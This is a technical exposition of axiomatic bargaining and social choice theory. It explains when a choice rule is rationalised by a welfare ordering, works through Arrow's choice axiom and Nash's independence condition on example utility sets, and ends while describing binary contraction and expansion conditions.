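# When a social choice rule maximises welfare: Arrow's choice axiom, restricted independence of irrelevant alternatives and scale invariance in bargaining

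## Feasible utility sets, choice rules and what it means to maximise welfare

Axiomatic bargaining theory is the branch of economics that studies how a group settles, or ought to settle, on one outcome when its members want different things. The mathematician John Nash founded it in 1950. It represents each possible agreement as a utility vector, a list of numbers with one entry per person, and studies rules that select vectors from those the group can reach. Social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's interests into one judgement, uses much the same objects.

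Suppose we know which utility vectors an arbitrator would select from every set that a group might face. The arbitrator behaves as a welfare maximiser would, whatever reasons they might give, if there is a single ranking of utility vectors from best to worst such that they always select the highest-ranked vectors available. If there is no such ranking, the selections depend on something besides how good each vector is for the group. The ranking must be the same for every set, because otherwise we could make any selections fit by ranking the selected vectors first in each set.

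### From agreements to feasible sets

In Nash's (1950) *The Bargaining Problem*, Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. They can barter but have no money, and each values a set of objects at the sum of the objects' individual values to him. Bill's possessions are worth 12 to him, and Jack's are worth 6 to Jack. If Bill trades everything but the box for the pen, the toy and the knife, he ends up with 24 and Jack with 11. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5 compared with no deal, so the swap is represented by the utility vector (12, 5) and no deal by (0, 0).

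A group's *feasible set* is the set of utility vectors for all the agreements open to it. We can set everyone's utility from disagreement to zero without loss of generality, because the kind of utilities Nash used have no natural zero. They also have no natural unit, so we can still multiply any person's utilities by any positive constant.

Replacing agreements with utility numbers discards information. A rule that uses only the utility pair (12, 5), for example, cannot take account of who made the box. Two negotiations with the same feasible set and disagreement point therefore get the same answer, however different they are physically. Kıbrıs (2008) notes in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that critics have objected to this.

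*Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*, a survey by Xu and Yoshihara (2020), uses feasible sets that contain only non-negative vectors, including at least one that gives everybody positive utility. The sets are compact (bounded, with their boundary included), so any continuous criterion reaches a maximum in the set. They are also *comprehensive*: if a vector is feasible, so is every non-negative vector that gives nobody more. This means people can throw utility away. The *comprehensive hull* of some vectors is the smallest comprehensive set that contains them, and it is a convenient way to write down an example.

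Two such sets, for two people, will serve throughout:

- A is the comprehensive hull of (4, 8), (6, 6) and (12, 1).
- B is the comprehensive hull of (4, 8) and (6, 6).

Person 1's utility is on the horizontal axis and person 2's is on the vertical. A is the area covered by three rectangles, each with one corner at the origin and the opposite corner at one of the three vectors. Its upper edge steps down from left to right, with height 8 from 0 to 4, height 6 from 4 to 6, and height 1 from 6 to 12. B is A without the part to the right of 6.

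The *individual maxima* of a feasible set S are the highest utilities each person could get in it. We write mᵢ(S) for person i's maximum and m(S) for the vector of all of them. The maxima are (12, 8) for A and (6, 8) for B, so removing (12, 1) halves person 1's maximum and doesn't change person 2's. Xu and Yoshihara call m(S) the ideal point. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, calls it the utopian point, which fits because the group can rarely reach it. For example, (12, 8) lies far outside A. Dividing each person's utility by that person's maximum gives *normalised utilities*. In A, the vector (6, 6) becomes (1/2, 3/4).

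### Lotteries and convexity

Nash required feasible sets to be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two feasible vectors stays inside the set. The justification is that people can agree to use lotteries. In an example from Kıbrıs, a couple disagree about whether to spend Sunday in the park or at the movies. They can agree to toss a coin, and if both evaluate gambles by expected utility, each person's utility from the toss is the average of that person's utilities from the two outings. Lotteries with other odds give the other points on the line.

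A is not convex, and lotteries would change it considerably. Take (4, 8) with probability 3/4 and (12, 1) with probability 1/4. Person 1 expects 6 and person 2 expects 6.25, which is better than (6, 6) for person 2 and leaves person 1 no worse off. So A describes a group that cannot or is not allowed to randomise, or whose members do not value gambles at their expected utility. Xu and Yoshihara point to Bishop's 1960 study of duopoly, in which two firms with unequal marginal costs face a non-convex set, and they remark that both assumptions behind convexity have come under growing scrutiny. In Peitler's simpler example, an arbitrator must give one indivisible object to one of two people. The useful options are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and allowing a coin toss adds (1/2, 1/2).

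Convexity also affects how many vectors a rule selects. On a convex set, the product of two people's utilities has a single maximiser, and Nash relied on this to speak of *the* solution. Without convexity, there can be ties. In an example from Xu and Yoshihara, the feasible set is the comprehensive hull of (3, 12), (6, 6) and (9, 4), and all three corners maximise the product at 36.

### Choice rules and the orderings behind them

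A *choice rule* F assigns to every feasible set S a non-empty collection F(S) of vectors from S. The bargaining literature calls it a solution. A *single-valued* rule always selects one vector, and a *multi-valued* rule may select several. When a rule selects several vectors, each counts as an acceptable settlement on its own, not as part of a compromise between them. As Peitler stresses, the rule does not specify how to break the tie.

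A *welfare ordering* is a ranking ≽ of utility vectors that is complete (for any x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both) and transitive (if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z). Read x ≽ y as "x is at least as good as y". The ordering *rationalises* the rule F if, for every feasible set S,

F(S) = {x in S : x ≽ y for every y in S}.

The equality requires a rule to select every vector that is tied for best. A rule might find the vectors with the highest product of utilities and, if there are several, select only the one that is best for person 1. The ordering by products does not rationalise this rule, because it ranks the discarded vectors level with the selected one. An ordering that compares products first, and person 1's utility when the products are equal, does rationalise it.

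Some papers vary this definition. Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, also require the ordering to be continuous and to rank x above y whenever x gives everyone more. Peters and Wakker (1991), in *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Revealed Group Preferences*, study single-valued rules on convex sets and first ask only whether the rule maximises some set of pairwise rankings. Unlike an ordering, these rankings can contain a cycle, with x over y, y over z and z over x. The standard test for whether a rule maximises an ordering is Arrow's choice axiom, which restricts how selections may change when a feasible set shrinks.

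A *welfare function* W gives each utility vector a number, with higher numbers for better vectors and equal numbers for ties. Every such function yields an ordering, but some orderings cannot be represented by one. In *Revealed Group Preferences on Non-Convex Choice Problems*, Ok and Zhou give conditions under which a multi-valued rule on sets that need not be convex maximises a continuous function.

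Rationalisation alone does not show that a rule maximises welfare. The rule that selects (0, 0) from every feasible set is rationalised by an ordering that ranks the zero vector first and everything else equally below it. The rule that selects the whole of every set is rationalised by universal indifference. Neither should be called a welfare ordering unless the rule also meets some condition that ties it to people's interests, usually efficiency.

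A vector x in S is *weakly Pareto efficient* if no vector in S gives everybody more than x does. It is *strongly Pareto efficient* if no vector in S gives somebody more and nobody less. In A, only the three corners (4, 8), (6, 6) and (12, 1) are strongly efficient. The whole staircase is weakly efficient, including (6, 4), where person 2 could gain 2 without anyone losing. A rule is weakly or strongly efficient if every vector it selects is. An intermediate requirement, common in recent papers, is that all selected vectors be weakly efficient and at least one be strongly efficient.

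The other basic condition is impartiality. A feasible set is symmetric if swapping people's utilities in any of its vectors gives another vector in the set. *Anonymity* requires a rule that selects x from a symmetric set to select every vector obtained from x by swapping people's utilities. For example, an anonymous rule that selects (4, 8) from the comprehensive hull of (4, 8) and (8, 4) must also select (8, 4). Nash's symmetry condition was more demanding, since it required equal utilities in the selected vector. This is harmless on convex sets, but in Peitler's example of a set containing only (0, 0), (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), it would force the group to disagree, because only (0, 0) gives everyone equal utility.

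### The standard rules

The table lists the most common rules and what each selects from A. Weighted Nash rules need fixed positive weights wᵢ that sum to one, which Kıbrıs interprets as bargaining power.

| Rule | Vectors x selected from S | Selection from A |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | largest sum x₁ + … + xₙ | (12, 1) |
| Maximin | largest value of the smallest xᵢ | (6, 6) |
| Egalitarian | all xᵢ equal, x weakly efficient | (6, 6) |
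| Nash | largest product x₁ × … × xₙ | (6, 6) |
| Weighted Nash | largest product of the powers xᵢ^wᵢ | (12, 1) for weights 3/4 and 1/4 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | all xᵢ/mᵢ(S) equal, x weakly efficient | (6, 4) |
| Relative utilitarian | largest sum x₁/m₁(S) + … + xₙ/mₙ(S) | (4, 8) |

At (4, 8), (6, 6) and (12, 1), the sums of utilities are 12, 12 and 13, and the products are 32, 36 and 12. Dividing person 1's utility by 12 and person 2's by 8 gives normalised sums of 4/3, 5/4 and 9/8. The utilitarian rule therefore ranks (12, 1) first before normalisation and last after it.

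Maximin and the egalitarian rule agree on A but are different rules. From the comprehensive hull of (4, 8) and (6, 4), the egalitarian rule selects only (4, 4), while maximin selects every vector in which the worse-off person has 4, including (4, 8) and (6, 4).

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule has a similar relative. The rule selects the last point of A on the line from the origin to the ideal point (12, 8). This point is (6, 4), where both people have half their maximum, and it is only weakly efficient. *Social Choice Rules with Responsibility for Individual Skills* (Nakamura, 2025) also considers the *relative maximin* rule, which maximises the smallest normalised utility and keeps all the ties. From A it selects everything between (6, 4) and (6, 6). A companion paper, *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions* (Nakamura, 2025), calls the maximin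 formula itself Kalai-Smorodinsky, on the ground that the two definitions are equivalent on convex sets. This is true for two people, but with three the rules can differ even on a convex set. If persons 1 and 2 share one unit of utility and person 3 can have up to one unit regardless, the original rule selects (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), while relative maximin also selects (1/2, 1/2, 1). In what follows, "Kalai-Smorodinsky" means the rule in the table.

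Some of these formulas, such as the sum, the smallest utility and the product, score a vector without reference to the set it comes from, so each is already a welfare function. The relative utilitarian score depends on the set, so (6, 6) scores 1.25 in A and 1.75 in B. A rule whose formula mentions individual maxima can still choose by a single ordering. For example, the companion paper also writes the Nash rule as the maximiser of the product of *normalised* utilities, which leaves its selections unchanged because normalising divides every product within a feasible set by the same constant. We therefore have to examine a rule's selections, not just its formula, to tell whether it chooses by a single ordering.

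### Whose ordering it is

The meaning of an ordering that rationalises a rule depends on whose ordering it is. If the rule is an arbitrator's, the ordering is a judgement about which settlements are better or fairer. In Xu and Yoshihara's version, a committee must draw up a fair arbitration scheme, and the rule expresses the preferences of the committee's majority.

Peters and Wakker borrow their interpretation of choices from consumer theory. A shopper who buys one basket when another was affordable reveals a preference for it, and by analogy bargainers who settle on x when y was feasible reveal a group preference for x. No member needs to have that preference in mind. If no ordering fits the group's choices, we learn something about how the group behaves, but it doesn't mean anyone is at fault. An arbitrator whose choices fit no ordering should explain why, though there may be a good reason.

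The ordering can also be the welfare criterion of a disinterested planner who observes everyone's utilities. In the paper on skills, Nakamura considers such a planner and assumes that utility levels and gains are comparable between people. Each person's maximum utility then measures abilities for which that person is responsible, and dividing by it is a moral decision. Nash assumed no such comparability. Without a common unit, a sum of utilities has no clear meaning, so Peitler reserves the utilitarian rule for cases where the numbers have absolute meaning, such as the amount each person would pay to bring an outcome about. Whether a rule should be scale invariant, meaning unaffected by the choice of unit, therefore depends partly on whose ordering it is taken to express.

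## Testing a rule: Arrow's choice axiom and Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives

A welfare ordering ranks two vectors the same way whichever feasible set they come from. So if we remove some vectors from a feasible set but keep the best one, it should still be the best. To test a choice rule, we therefore take two feasible sets, one inside the other, and compare what the rule selects from each.

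### Nash's condition and Arrow's axiom

Nash stated his version for rules that select a single vector. Write c(S) for the vector that the rule selects from S. *Nash's independence condition* is:

If S ⊆ T and c(T) is in S, then c(S) = c(T).

This condition is usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The irrelevant alternatives are the vectors in T but not in S, none of which the rule selected from T.

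The economist Kenneth Arrow published a version for multi-valued rules in 1959. *Arrow's choice axiom* is:

If S ⊆ T and F(T) ∩ S is non-empty, then F(S) = F(T) ∩ S.

F(T) ∩ S is the set of vectors that the rule selects from T and that are still feasible in S. Suppose T is the comprehensive hull of (3, 12), (6, 6) and (9, 4), and S is the comprehensive hull of the first two. The Nash rule selects all three corners from T, so the axiom requires it to select exactly (3, 12) and (6, 6) from S. Selecting only (6, 6) would violate the axiom, and so would adding a third vector. If none of the vectors selected from T is feasible in S, the axiom doesn't restrict F(S).

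The two conditions agree for single-valued rules. If F(T) contains only c(T), then F(T) ∩ S is non-empty exactly when c(T) is in S. In that case F(T) ∩ S contains only c(T), so the equation in Arrow's axiom reduces to c(S) = c(T). Xu and Yoshihara accordingly present Arrow's axiom, which they call *contraction independence*, as an extension of Nash's condition.

### Why every maximiser passes

Suppose an ordering ≽ rationalises F. Let S be a subset of T, and let z be a vector in S that F selects from T. We need to show that F(S) = F(T) ∩ S.

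1. Take any x in F(T) ∩ S. It is at least as good as everything in T, and therefore as everything in S, so the rule selects it from S.
2. Take any x in F(S). Since z is in S, x ≽ z. Since the rule selects z from T, z ≽ y for every y in T. By transitivity x ≽ y for every y in T, so the rule selects x from T as well.

The argument does not depend on efficiency, continuity or the shape of the sets. If a rule violates the axiom even once, no ordering rationalises it.

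Arrow's 1959 theorem is the converse for finite sets. Le Breton and Weymark (2002), in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, state that if a rule selects from every non-empty finite subset of some universe of alternatives, then an ordering rationalises the rule if and only if the rule satisfies Arrow's choice axiom. Only one ordering can do this, because x ≽ y must mean that the rule selects x from {x, y}, either alone or together with y.

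The ranking is complete because the rule must select something from each pair. To show that it is transitive, suppose x ≽ y and y ≽ z, and consider what the rule selects from {x, y, z}. If it selects z, it also selects y, by the axiom applied to {y, z}, because it selects y from that pair. If it selects y, it also selects x, by the same reasoning with {x, y}. So it selects x from the triple in every case, and by the axiom it selects x from {x, z}, which is what x ≽ z means.

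We still have to check that this ordering rationalises the rule. If the rule selects x from S, then by the axiom it also selects x from {x, y} for every y in S, so x is at least as good as everything in S. Conversely, suppose x is at least as good as everything in S, and let z be a vector that the rule selects from S. The rule selects x from {x, z} because x is at least as good as z. By the axiom, F({x, z}) = F(S) ∩ {x, z}, so x is in F(S).

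Feasible utility sets are infinite, so Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Le Breton and Weymark also report a generalisation that Hansson proved in 1968, which requires only that the union of any two sets in the domain is also in the domain. The union of two compact comprehensive sets is compact and comprehensive, so Hansson's theorem covers feasible sets like A and B. A rule on all such sets therefore has a rationalising ordering exactly when it satisfies Arrow's axiom. The domain of convex sets doesn't meet Hansson's condition, because the union of two convex sets may not be convex.

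In the generalisation, the ordering may no longer be unique. Le Breton and Weymark give an example with four alternatives, w, x, y and z, and a rule that selects only from sets with at least three members. If the rule selects w and x from all four, the axiom determines every other selection, and y and z are never selected. The ordering therefore fits the rule whether we rank y above z, below it or level with it.

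### The other condition with the same name

Arrow's better-known impossibility theorem uses a different condition that is also called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains, concerns procedures that derive a social ordering from people's preferences. Its independence condition requires that if each person ranks x and y the same way in two situations, the social ranking of x and y is also the same in both, even if people's other preferences differ. Arrow showed that when there are at least three alternatives and people may have any preferences, no procedure satisfies this condition, respects unanimous strict preferences and avoids making one person a dictator.

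Le Breton and Weymark distinguish choice-consistency conditions from independence conditions. A choice-consistency condition, such as Arrow's choice axiom, relates choices from different sets while preferences stay fixed. An independence condition, such as the one in Arrow's impossibility theorem, relates choices from the same set under different preferences.

A small election shows that a rule can satisfy one of these conditions and violate the other. Five voters rank three candidates using the Borda count, which here gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. Three voters rank x first, y second and z third, and two rank y first, z second and x third. The scores are 6 for x, 7 for y and 2 for z. If the two voters in the minority move z to last place, x has 8 points and y still has 7. So x overtakes y although no voter has changed how they rank x relative to y, which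 violates the independence condition in Arrow's impossibility theorem.

Whether the Borda count also violates Arrow's choice axiom depends on how votes are counted after a candidate withdraws. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, distinguish two procedures. In the global count, everyone keeps the score from the original ballots, and the remaining candidate with the most points wins. This maximises a fixed ordering, so it satisfies the axiom. In the local count, officials erase the withdrawn candidate's name and score the ballots again. This violates the axiom, because if z withdraws from the original election, x beats y by 3 points to 2, although y won when z was standing.

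Holliday and Pacuit quote a 1983 warning by the economist Kotaro Suzumura about "unfortunate confusions" between Arrow's independence condition and axioms of choice consistency, and they mention a common allegation that Arrow himself mixed them up. Because the two are distinct, the impossibility theorem is no objection to Nash's condition in bargaining. Le Breton and Weymark's version of the theorem for choices lists Arrow's choice axiom and an independence condition as separate assumptions, and the second requires selections to depend only on preferences among feasible alternatives. Rules of the kind Nash studied already do not depend on preferences about infeasible agreements, because a feasible set contains no information about them.

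### Contraction and expansion

We can split Arrow's axiom in two. For S ⊆ T:

- *Contraction half*: every vector in F(T) ∩ S is in F(S).
- *Expansion half*: if F(T) ∩ S is non-empty, every vector in F(S) is in F(T).

The economist Amartya Sen called the contraction half *alpha*. Holliday and Pacuit illustrate it with a story attributed to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. A diner offered apple or blueberry pie takes apple, but switches to blueberry when cherry is also available. Since the diner chooses blueberry from the larger set and it is still available in the smaller one, alpha requires the diner to choose blueberry there too, not apple.

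Sen's *beta* is a weaker version of the expansion half. *The Satisfiability Problem for Boolean Set Theory with a Choice Correspondence* (2017) defines it as the condition that if S ⊆ T and F(S) and F(T) have a member in common, then F(S) ⊆ F(T). The expansion half has the same conclusion but applies more often, because it requires only that some vector in F(T) be feasible in S, even if the rule does not select it from S. Brandt and Dong (2022), in *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions*, call the expansion half *beta plus* and trace it to a 1976 paper by Bordes.

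The diner satisfies beta because beta applies only when the diner chooses some option from both menus, which doesn't happen here. But the diner violates beta plus. The diner chooses blueberry from the larger menu, and blueberry is also on the smaller one, so beta plus requires the diner to choose apple, the selection from the smaller menu, from the larger menu too.

Beta and beta plus are equivalent when alpha holds. Under alpha, any option in F(T) that is still available in S is also in F(S), so if there is such an option, the two selections share a member. This is why alpha with either beta or beta plus is equivalent to Arrow's axiom. Nakada and Nakamura call the expansion half of the axiom Sen's beta, but the condition they state is beta plus, which makes no difference to the axiom as a whole.

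Every single-valued rule satisfies beta trivially, because two selections with one member each are either identical or disjoint. For such rules, alpha and beta plus each reduce to Nash's condition, so a single-valued rule satisfies both halves of Arrow's axiom or neither.

A multi-valued rule can satisfy one half of the axiom and fail the other. The rule that selects every weakly efficient vector satisfies the contraction half, because if nothing in T is better for everybody than a given vector, nothing in a subset of T is either. It fails the expansion half on our two example sets. No vector in B gives person 1 more than 6, so (6, 0.5) is weakly efficient in B. It isn't weakly efficient in A, because (12, 1) is better for both people. But (6, 6) is weakly efficient in both sets, so the expansion half would require the rule to select (6, 0.5) from A.

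Brandt and Dong give an example of the reverse. A rule selects x and y from {x, y, z}, only x from {x, y}, only y from {y, z} and only x from {x, z}. The expansion half holds because every vector the rule selects from a pair is also one it selects from the triple. The contraction half fails because the rule selects y from the triple but not from {x, y}.

In the proof that maximisers pass, only the second step, which covers the expansion half, used transitivity. So if a rule violates the contraction half, there is no fixed pairwise ranking, even one with cycles or gaps, under which it always selects the vectors that are at least as good as all the others. A rule that violates only the expansion half might still follow such a ranking, and Nakada and Nakamura argue that this can be reasonable when some vectors are not comparable.

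### Running the test from A to B

A is the comprehensive hull of (4, 8), (6, 6) and (12, 1), and B is A without the part to the right of 6. The table compares five rules.

| Rule | Selection from A | Still feasible in B? | Selection from B | Arrow's axiom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (6, 6) | yes | (6, 6) | satisfied |
| Egalitarian | (6, 6) | yes | (6, 6) | satisfied |
| Utilitarian | (12, 1) | no | (4, 8) and (6, 6) | does not apply |
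| Relative utilitarian | (4, 8) | yes | (6, 6) | violated |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (6, 4) | yes | (4.5, 6) | violated |

The Nash rule compares the products 32, 36 and 12 in A. Removing the last of them leaves 36 as the largest.

Under the relative utilitarian rule, contracting A to B changes the scores of the vectors that remain. In A, (4, 8), (6, 6) and (12, 1) score 1.333, 1.25 and 1.125. In B, person 1's maximum is 6 instead of 12, so (4, 8) scores 4/6 + 8/8 = 1.667 and (6, 6) scores 6/6 + 6/8 = 1.75, which reverses their order. No ordering can rationalise this rule, because it would have to rank (4, 8) above (6, 6) to fit the choice from A and below it to fit the choice from B.

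Contracting A to B moves the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule's ideal point from (12, 8) to (6, 8). The line from the origin to the ideal point becomes steeper and meets the frontier of B at (4.5, 6). The rule selects this point, where both people get three quarters of their maximum. But (6, 4), the selection from A, is still feasible in B, so the axiom requires the rule to select it again.

The two rules fail in opposite directions. Removing (12, 1) halves person 1's maximum utility. Person 1's utility then falls from 6 to 4.5 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, but rises from 4 to 6 under the relative utilitarian rule. The relative utilitarian rule divides each person's utility by their maximum, so halving person 1's maximum doubles the weight of each unit of person 1's utility in the sum.

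The relative maximin rule, which keeps all ties, violates both halves of the axiom. In A it selects every point from (6, 4) to (6, 6), and in B every point from (4.5, 6) to (6, 6). It violates the contraction half because it does not select (6, 4) from B, although (6, 4) is still feasible there. It violates the expansion half because it selects (4.5, 6) from B but not from A, although it selects (6, 6) from both.

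A rule satisfies Arrow's axiom only if *no* pair of feasible sets violates it, so one violation shows that the rule maximises no ordering, but passing on one pair shows very little. The step from A to B doesn't test the utilitarian rule, because the vector it selects from A is not in B. Rules that fail from A to B can pass on other pairs. If we shrink A by replacing the corner (6, 6) with (6, 5), the individual maxima are still 12 and 8, the relative utilitarian rule still selects (4, 8), and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule still selects (6, 4). Both rules pass whenever the two sets have the same individual maxima. Xu and Yoshihara call this restricted form of the axiom weak contraction independence.

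A rule that passes the test from A to B can still fail it elsewhere. Xu and Yoshihara describe an *equitable Nash* rule, which first finds the vectors with the largest product and then keeps those whose smallest normalised utility is highest. It selects (6, 6) from both A and B. It also selects only (6, 6) from the comprehensive hull of (3, 12), (6, 6) and (9, 4), where all three products are 36 and the normalised utilities of (6, 6) are 2/3 and 1/2. Removing (3, 12) lowers person 2's maximum from 12 to 6. The normalised utilities become (2/3, 1) for (6, 6) and (1, 2/3) for (9, 4), so the rule now selects both vectors, which violates the axiom.

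If we have a rule's formula, we can try to show that the rule passes by looking for an ordering that it maximises. The Nash rule passes on every pair because it maximises the ordering given by the product of utilities. If we have only a record of an arbitrator's past decisions, we can find a violation, but we can't rule out one in the next case.

### Should losing an unselected option matter?

Arrow's axiom is an uncontroversial test of whether a rule maximises an ordering. The dispute is over whether a *good* rule has to pass it, and Nakamura notes that Nash's condition has long been criticised.

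The main complaint about Nash's condition is that the settlement must stay the same, if it is still available, even when the set of alternatives shrinks in a way that damages one side's position. Nakada and Nakamura find this complaint in Luce and Raiffa (1957), Roth (1979) and Thomson (1994). Thomson considered a contraction skewed against one person and asked, "why should the compromise be prevented from moving against him?" The blog post *independence and implementation* (2011) quotes a more specific version, in which the only alternatives removed are those that give one person more than the original settlement and the other person less. Their removal seems relevant to what the settlement should be, yet Nash's condition does not allow the settlement to change.

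The step from A to B is a contraction of this kind for the Nash rule. Every vector we remove gives person 1 more than 6 and person 2 at most 1. In A, person 1 accepts half of their maximum to settle at (6, 6). In B, 6 is the most person 1 could get under any agreement, while person 2 gets 6 out of a possible 8. Person 2 could fairly complain that person 1 no longer concedes anything.

Nash defended the condition by arguing that if two rational people would agree that c(T) is a fair bargain when T is the set of possibilities, they should also be willing to make a less restrictive agreement not to seek any bargain outside S, where S contains c(T). That agreement makes S the set of possibilities, so c(S) should equal c(T).

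In this argument, person 1 signs away (12, 1) and the settlement stays at (6, 6). But if the rule were Kalai-Smorodinsky, giving up (12, 1) would lower person 1's utility, so they would refuse. They can sign safely only if they already know that the settlement won't change, which is what the argument is supposed to prove. The argument also treats people who gave up an option after settling on (6, 6) as if they were in the same position as people who never had it.

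*independence and implementation* attributes a more practical defence to Nash. People often do not know exactly which alternatives are available, and a proposed compromise competes only with others that are not too different from it. This is a good reason not to let a settlement depend on person 1's claim that an agreement worth 12 could be arranged. The defence is weaker when everybody knows that (12, 1) is feasible. The paper also concedes that an investigator should perhaps model the missing information explicitly.

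A third defence is that if an arbitrator's selections express judgements about which settlements are fairer, then whether (6, 6) is fairer than (4, 8) should not depend on a third settlement that nobody will adopt. Such dependence also gives people a reason to fight over unselected options. Under the relative utilitarian rule, person 1 gets 4 in A and 6 in B, and so gains by making (12, 1) impossible before the arbitrator arrives. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, person 2 would gain from this instead, moving from 4 to 6.

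Critics can reply that such an arbitrator is consistent but judges settlements by more than their utility vectors. They may hold that a fair settlement gives people equal shares of what they could have had, so that (6, 6) in A is a different settlement from (6, 6) in B. I think the disagreement depends mainly on whether the individual maxima are part of what makes a settlement fair. If they are, Arrow's axiom leaves out something that matters, but if they only describe opportunities that the group has turned down, there is no reason to let them change the ranking.

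The last defence appeals to solidarity and addresses Thomson's question more directly. Xu and Yoshihara, reporting their work from 2008, propose that when the feasible set changes, nobody should lose utility if someone else gains. Both rules that fail the test from A to B violate this condition. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, for instance, person 2 gains 2 and person 1 loses 1.5, even though the change only removes options.

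If a single-valued, strongly efficient rule satisfies solidarity, it also satisfies Nash's condition that c(S) = c(T) whenever S ⊆ T and c(T) is in S. Suppose instead that c(S) differs from c(T). By solidarity, one of the two vectors gives somebody more and nobody less than the other. Both vectors are in both sets, so the worse one is not strongly efficient in the set it was chosen from, which contradicts the assumption that the rule is strongly efficient.

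But solidarity is hard to accept as a general principle for single-valued, strongly efficient rules. From the comprehensive hull of (4, 8) and (8, 4), such a rule must select one of the two corners. If that corner is removed, the rule must select the remaining one, which makes one person better off and the other worse off. So a defender of Nash's condition has to apply solidarity only when the selected vector remains feasible, and explain why it does not apply otherwise. The egalitarian rule needs no such exception, because it always gives everyone the same utility, but it is only weakly efficient. Solidarity on its own therefore supports the egalitarian rule more than the Nash rule.

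One can reject Nash's condition as a premise and still accept the Nash rule. In *Fair Bargains*, Mariotti replaces the condition with the Suppes-Sen principle, which rules out a vector if another feasible vector is better for everybody after we swap people's utilities in one of them. He also requires that the choice of utility units make no difference. If we multiply person 1's utilities in A by 1.4, (6, 6) becomes (8.4, 6) and (4, 8) becomes (5.6, 8). Swapping the second gives (8, 5.6), which is worse than (8.4, 6) for both people, so the principle rules out (4, 8). Multiplying by 0.4 instead eliminates (12, 1) in the same way. Neither step compares selections from two different feasible sets.

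## Building the welfare ordering from choices between two outcomes

For rules on compact comprehensive sets, Hansson's theorem guarantees that Arrow's axiom is enough for a rationalising ordering to exist, but it gives no convenient way to find one. With finite sets, we could read the ordering off what the rule selects from {x, y}. A comprehensive set cannot consist of just two vectors, and the nearest substitute is their comprehensive hull. Write H(x, y) for the hull of x and y, and H(x, y, z) for the hull of three vectors. The procedure is then:

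x ≽ y if the rule selects x from H(x, y).

To learn how an arbitrator ranks (4, 8) and (6, 6), for example, we ask what they would select from B, the hull of these two vectors. The Nash rule selects (6, 6). It also selects (6, 6) from the hull of (6, 6) and (12, 1), and (4, 8) from the hull of (4, 8) and (12, 1). So it ranks the three corners of A in the order (6, 6), (4, 8), (12, 1), and it selects the top-ranked corner, (6, 6), from A.

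The procedure fails for some vectors that give somebody nothing. The hull of (5, 0) and (0, 5) is a pair of line segments along the axes. No vector in it gives both people positive utility, so it is not a feasible set and the rule selects nothing from it. The usual remedy is to assume *strict individual rationality*, which means that every selected vector gives everybody more than the zero they would get from disagreement. We can then place all vectors containing a zero in a tie at the bottom of the ranking, since the rule never selects them. The Nash, maximin and egalitarian rules meet this condition, but the utilitarian rule violates it by selecting (5, 0) from the hull of (5, 0) and (1, 1).

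### Why the ranking works

Suppose that a rule F is strongly efficient and strictly individually rational and satisfies Arrow's choice axiom. Let x, y and z be vectors that give everybody positive utility.

*The ranking is complete.* Any vector in H(x, y) other than x and y gives somebody less, and nobody more, than at least one of them does, so strong efficiency rules it out. Since the rule must select something, it selects x, y or both.

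*The ranking is transitive.* Suppose x ≽ y and y ≽ z, and let T be H(x, y, z). By strong efficiency, the rule selects one or more of x, y and z from T, and nothing else.

1. If it selects z from T, then z is still available in H(y, z), so Arrow's axiom gives F(H(y, z)) = F(T) ∩ H(y, z). The rule selects y from H(y, z) because y ≽ z. It therefore selects y from T too.
2. If it selects y from T, the same argument with H(x, y) shows that it also selects x from T.
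3. So it selects x from T in every case. Since x is still available in H(x, z), the rule selects x there as well, which means x ≽ z.

*The ranking reproduces every selection.* Any feasible set S is comprehensive, so it contains all of H(x, y) whenever it contains x and y. If the rule selects x from S, Arrow's axiom requires it to select x from H(x, y) for every positive y in S, so x is at least as good as everything in S. The converse, that the rule selects every top-ranked vector, follows by the same argument as for finite sets, with hulls in place of pairs.

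Unlike the finite case, this construction needs efficiency, which ensures that the choice from the hull is one of its two corners. If every feasible set had to be convex, we could not compare x and y this way, because H(x, y) is convex only if one of the vectors is at least as good for everybody as the other.

Any ordering that rationalises the rule must agree with the one constructed here on positive vectors, because the best vector in H(x, y) is always x or y, and the rule's selection shows which is better or that they are tied. The ordering also respects Pareto improvements. If x gives somebody more than y and nobody less, then H(x, y) is just the hull of x, and x is the only strongly efficient vector in it, so x ranks strictly above y.

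### Good behaviour on pairs is not enough

The relative utilitarian rule, which maximises the sum of normalised utilities, shows why we must check the third step. Take two people, and suppose x gives person 1 more while y gives person 2 more. The individual maxima of H(x, y) are x₁ and y₂. The score of x is therefore 1 + x₂/y₂, and the score of y is y₁/x₁ + 1. The rule selects x alone exactly when x₂/y₂ > y₁/x₁, which we can rearrange as

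x₁x₂ > y₁y₂.

This is the Nash rule's criterion, so when two people choose from the hull of two positive vectors, the relative utilitarian rule and the Nash rule make the same selection, and the procedure produces the same complete and transitive ranking for both.

This ranking is wrong for the relative utilitarian rule. It puts (6, 6) above (4, 8), but the rule selects (4, 8) from A. Person 1's maximum in A is 12, at the third corner, and an investigator cannot learn from choices between the other two corners how that maximum affects their scores. An investigator who had seen only choices between two efficient vectors could not tell which of the two rules an arbitrator was using.

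### Two conditions on pairs

In the proof, every use of Arrow's axiom compares a feasible set with the hull of two of its vectors. Xu and Yoshihara (2013), in *Rationality and solutions to nonconvex bargaining problems*, therefore replace the axiom with two conditions about such comparisons:

- *Binary contraction*: if the rule selects x from S, then it selects x from H(x, y) for every y in S.
- *Binary expansion*: if the rule selects exactly x and y from H(x, y), then from any feasible set containing both, it selects both or neither.

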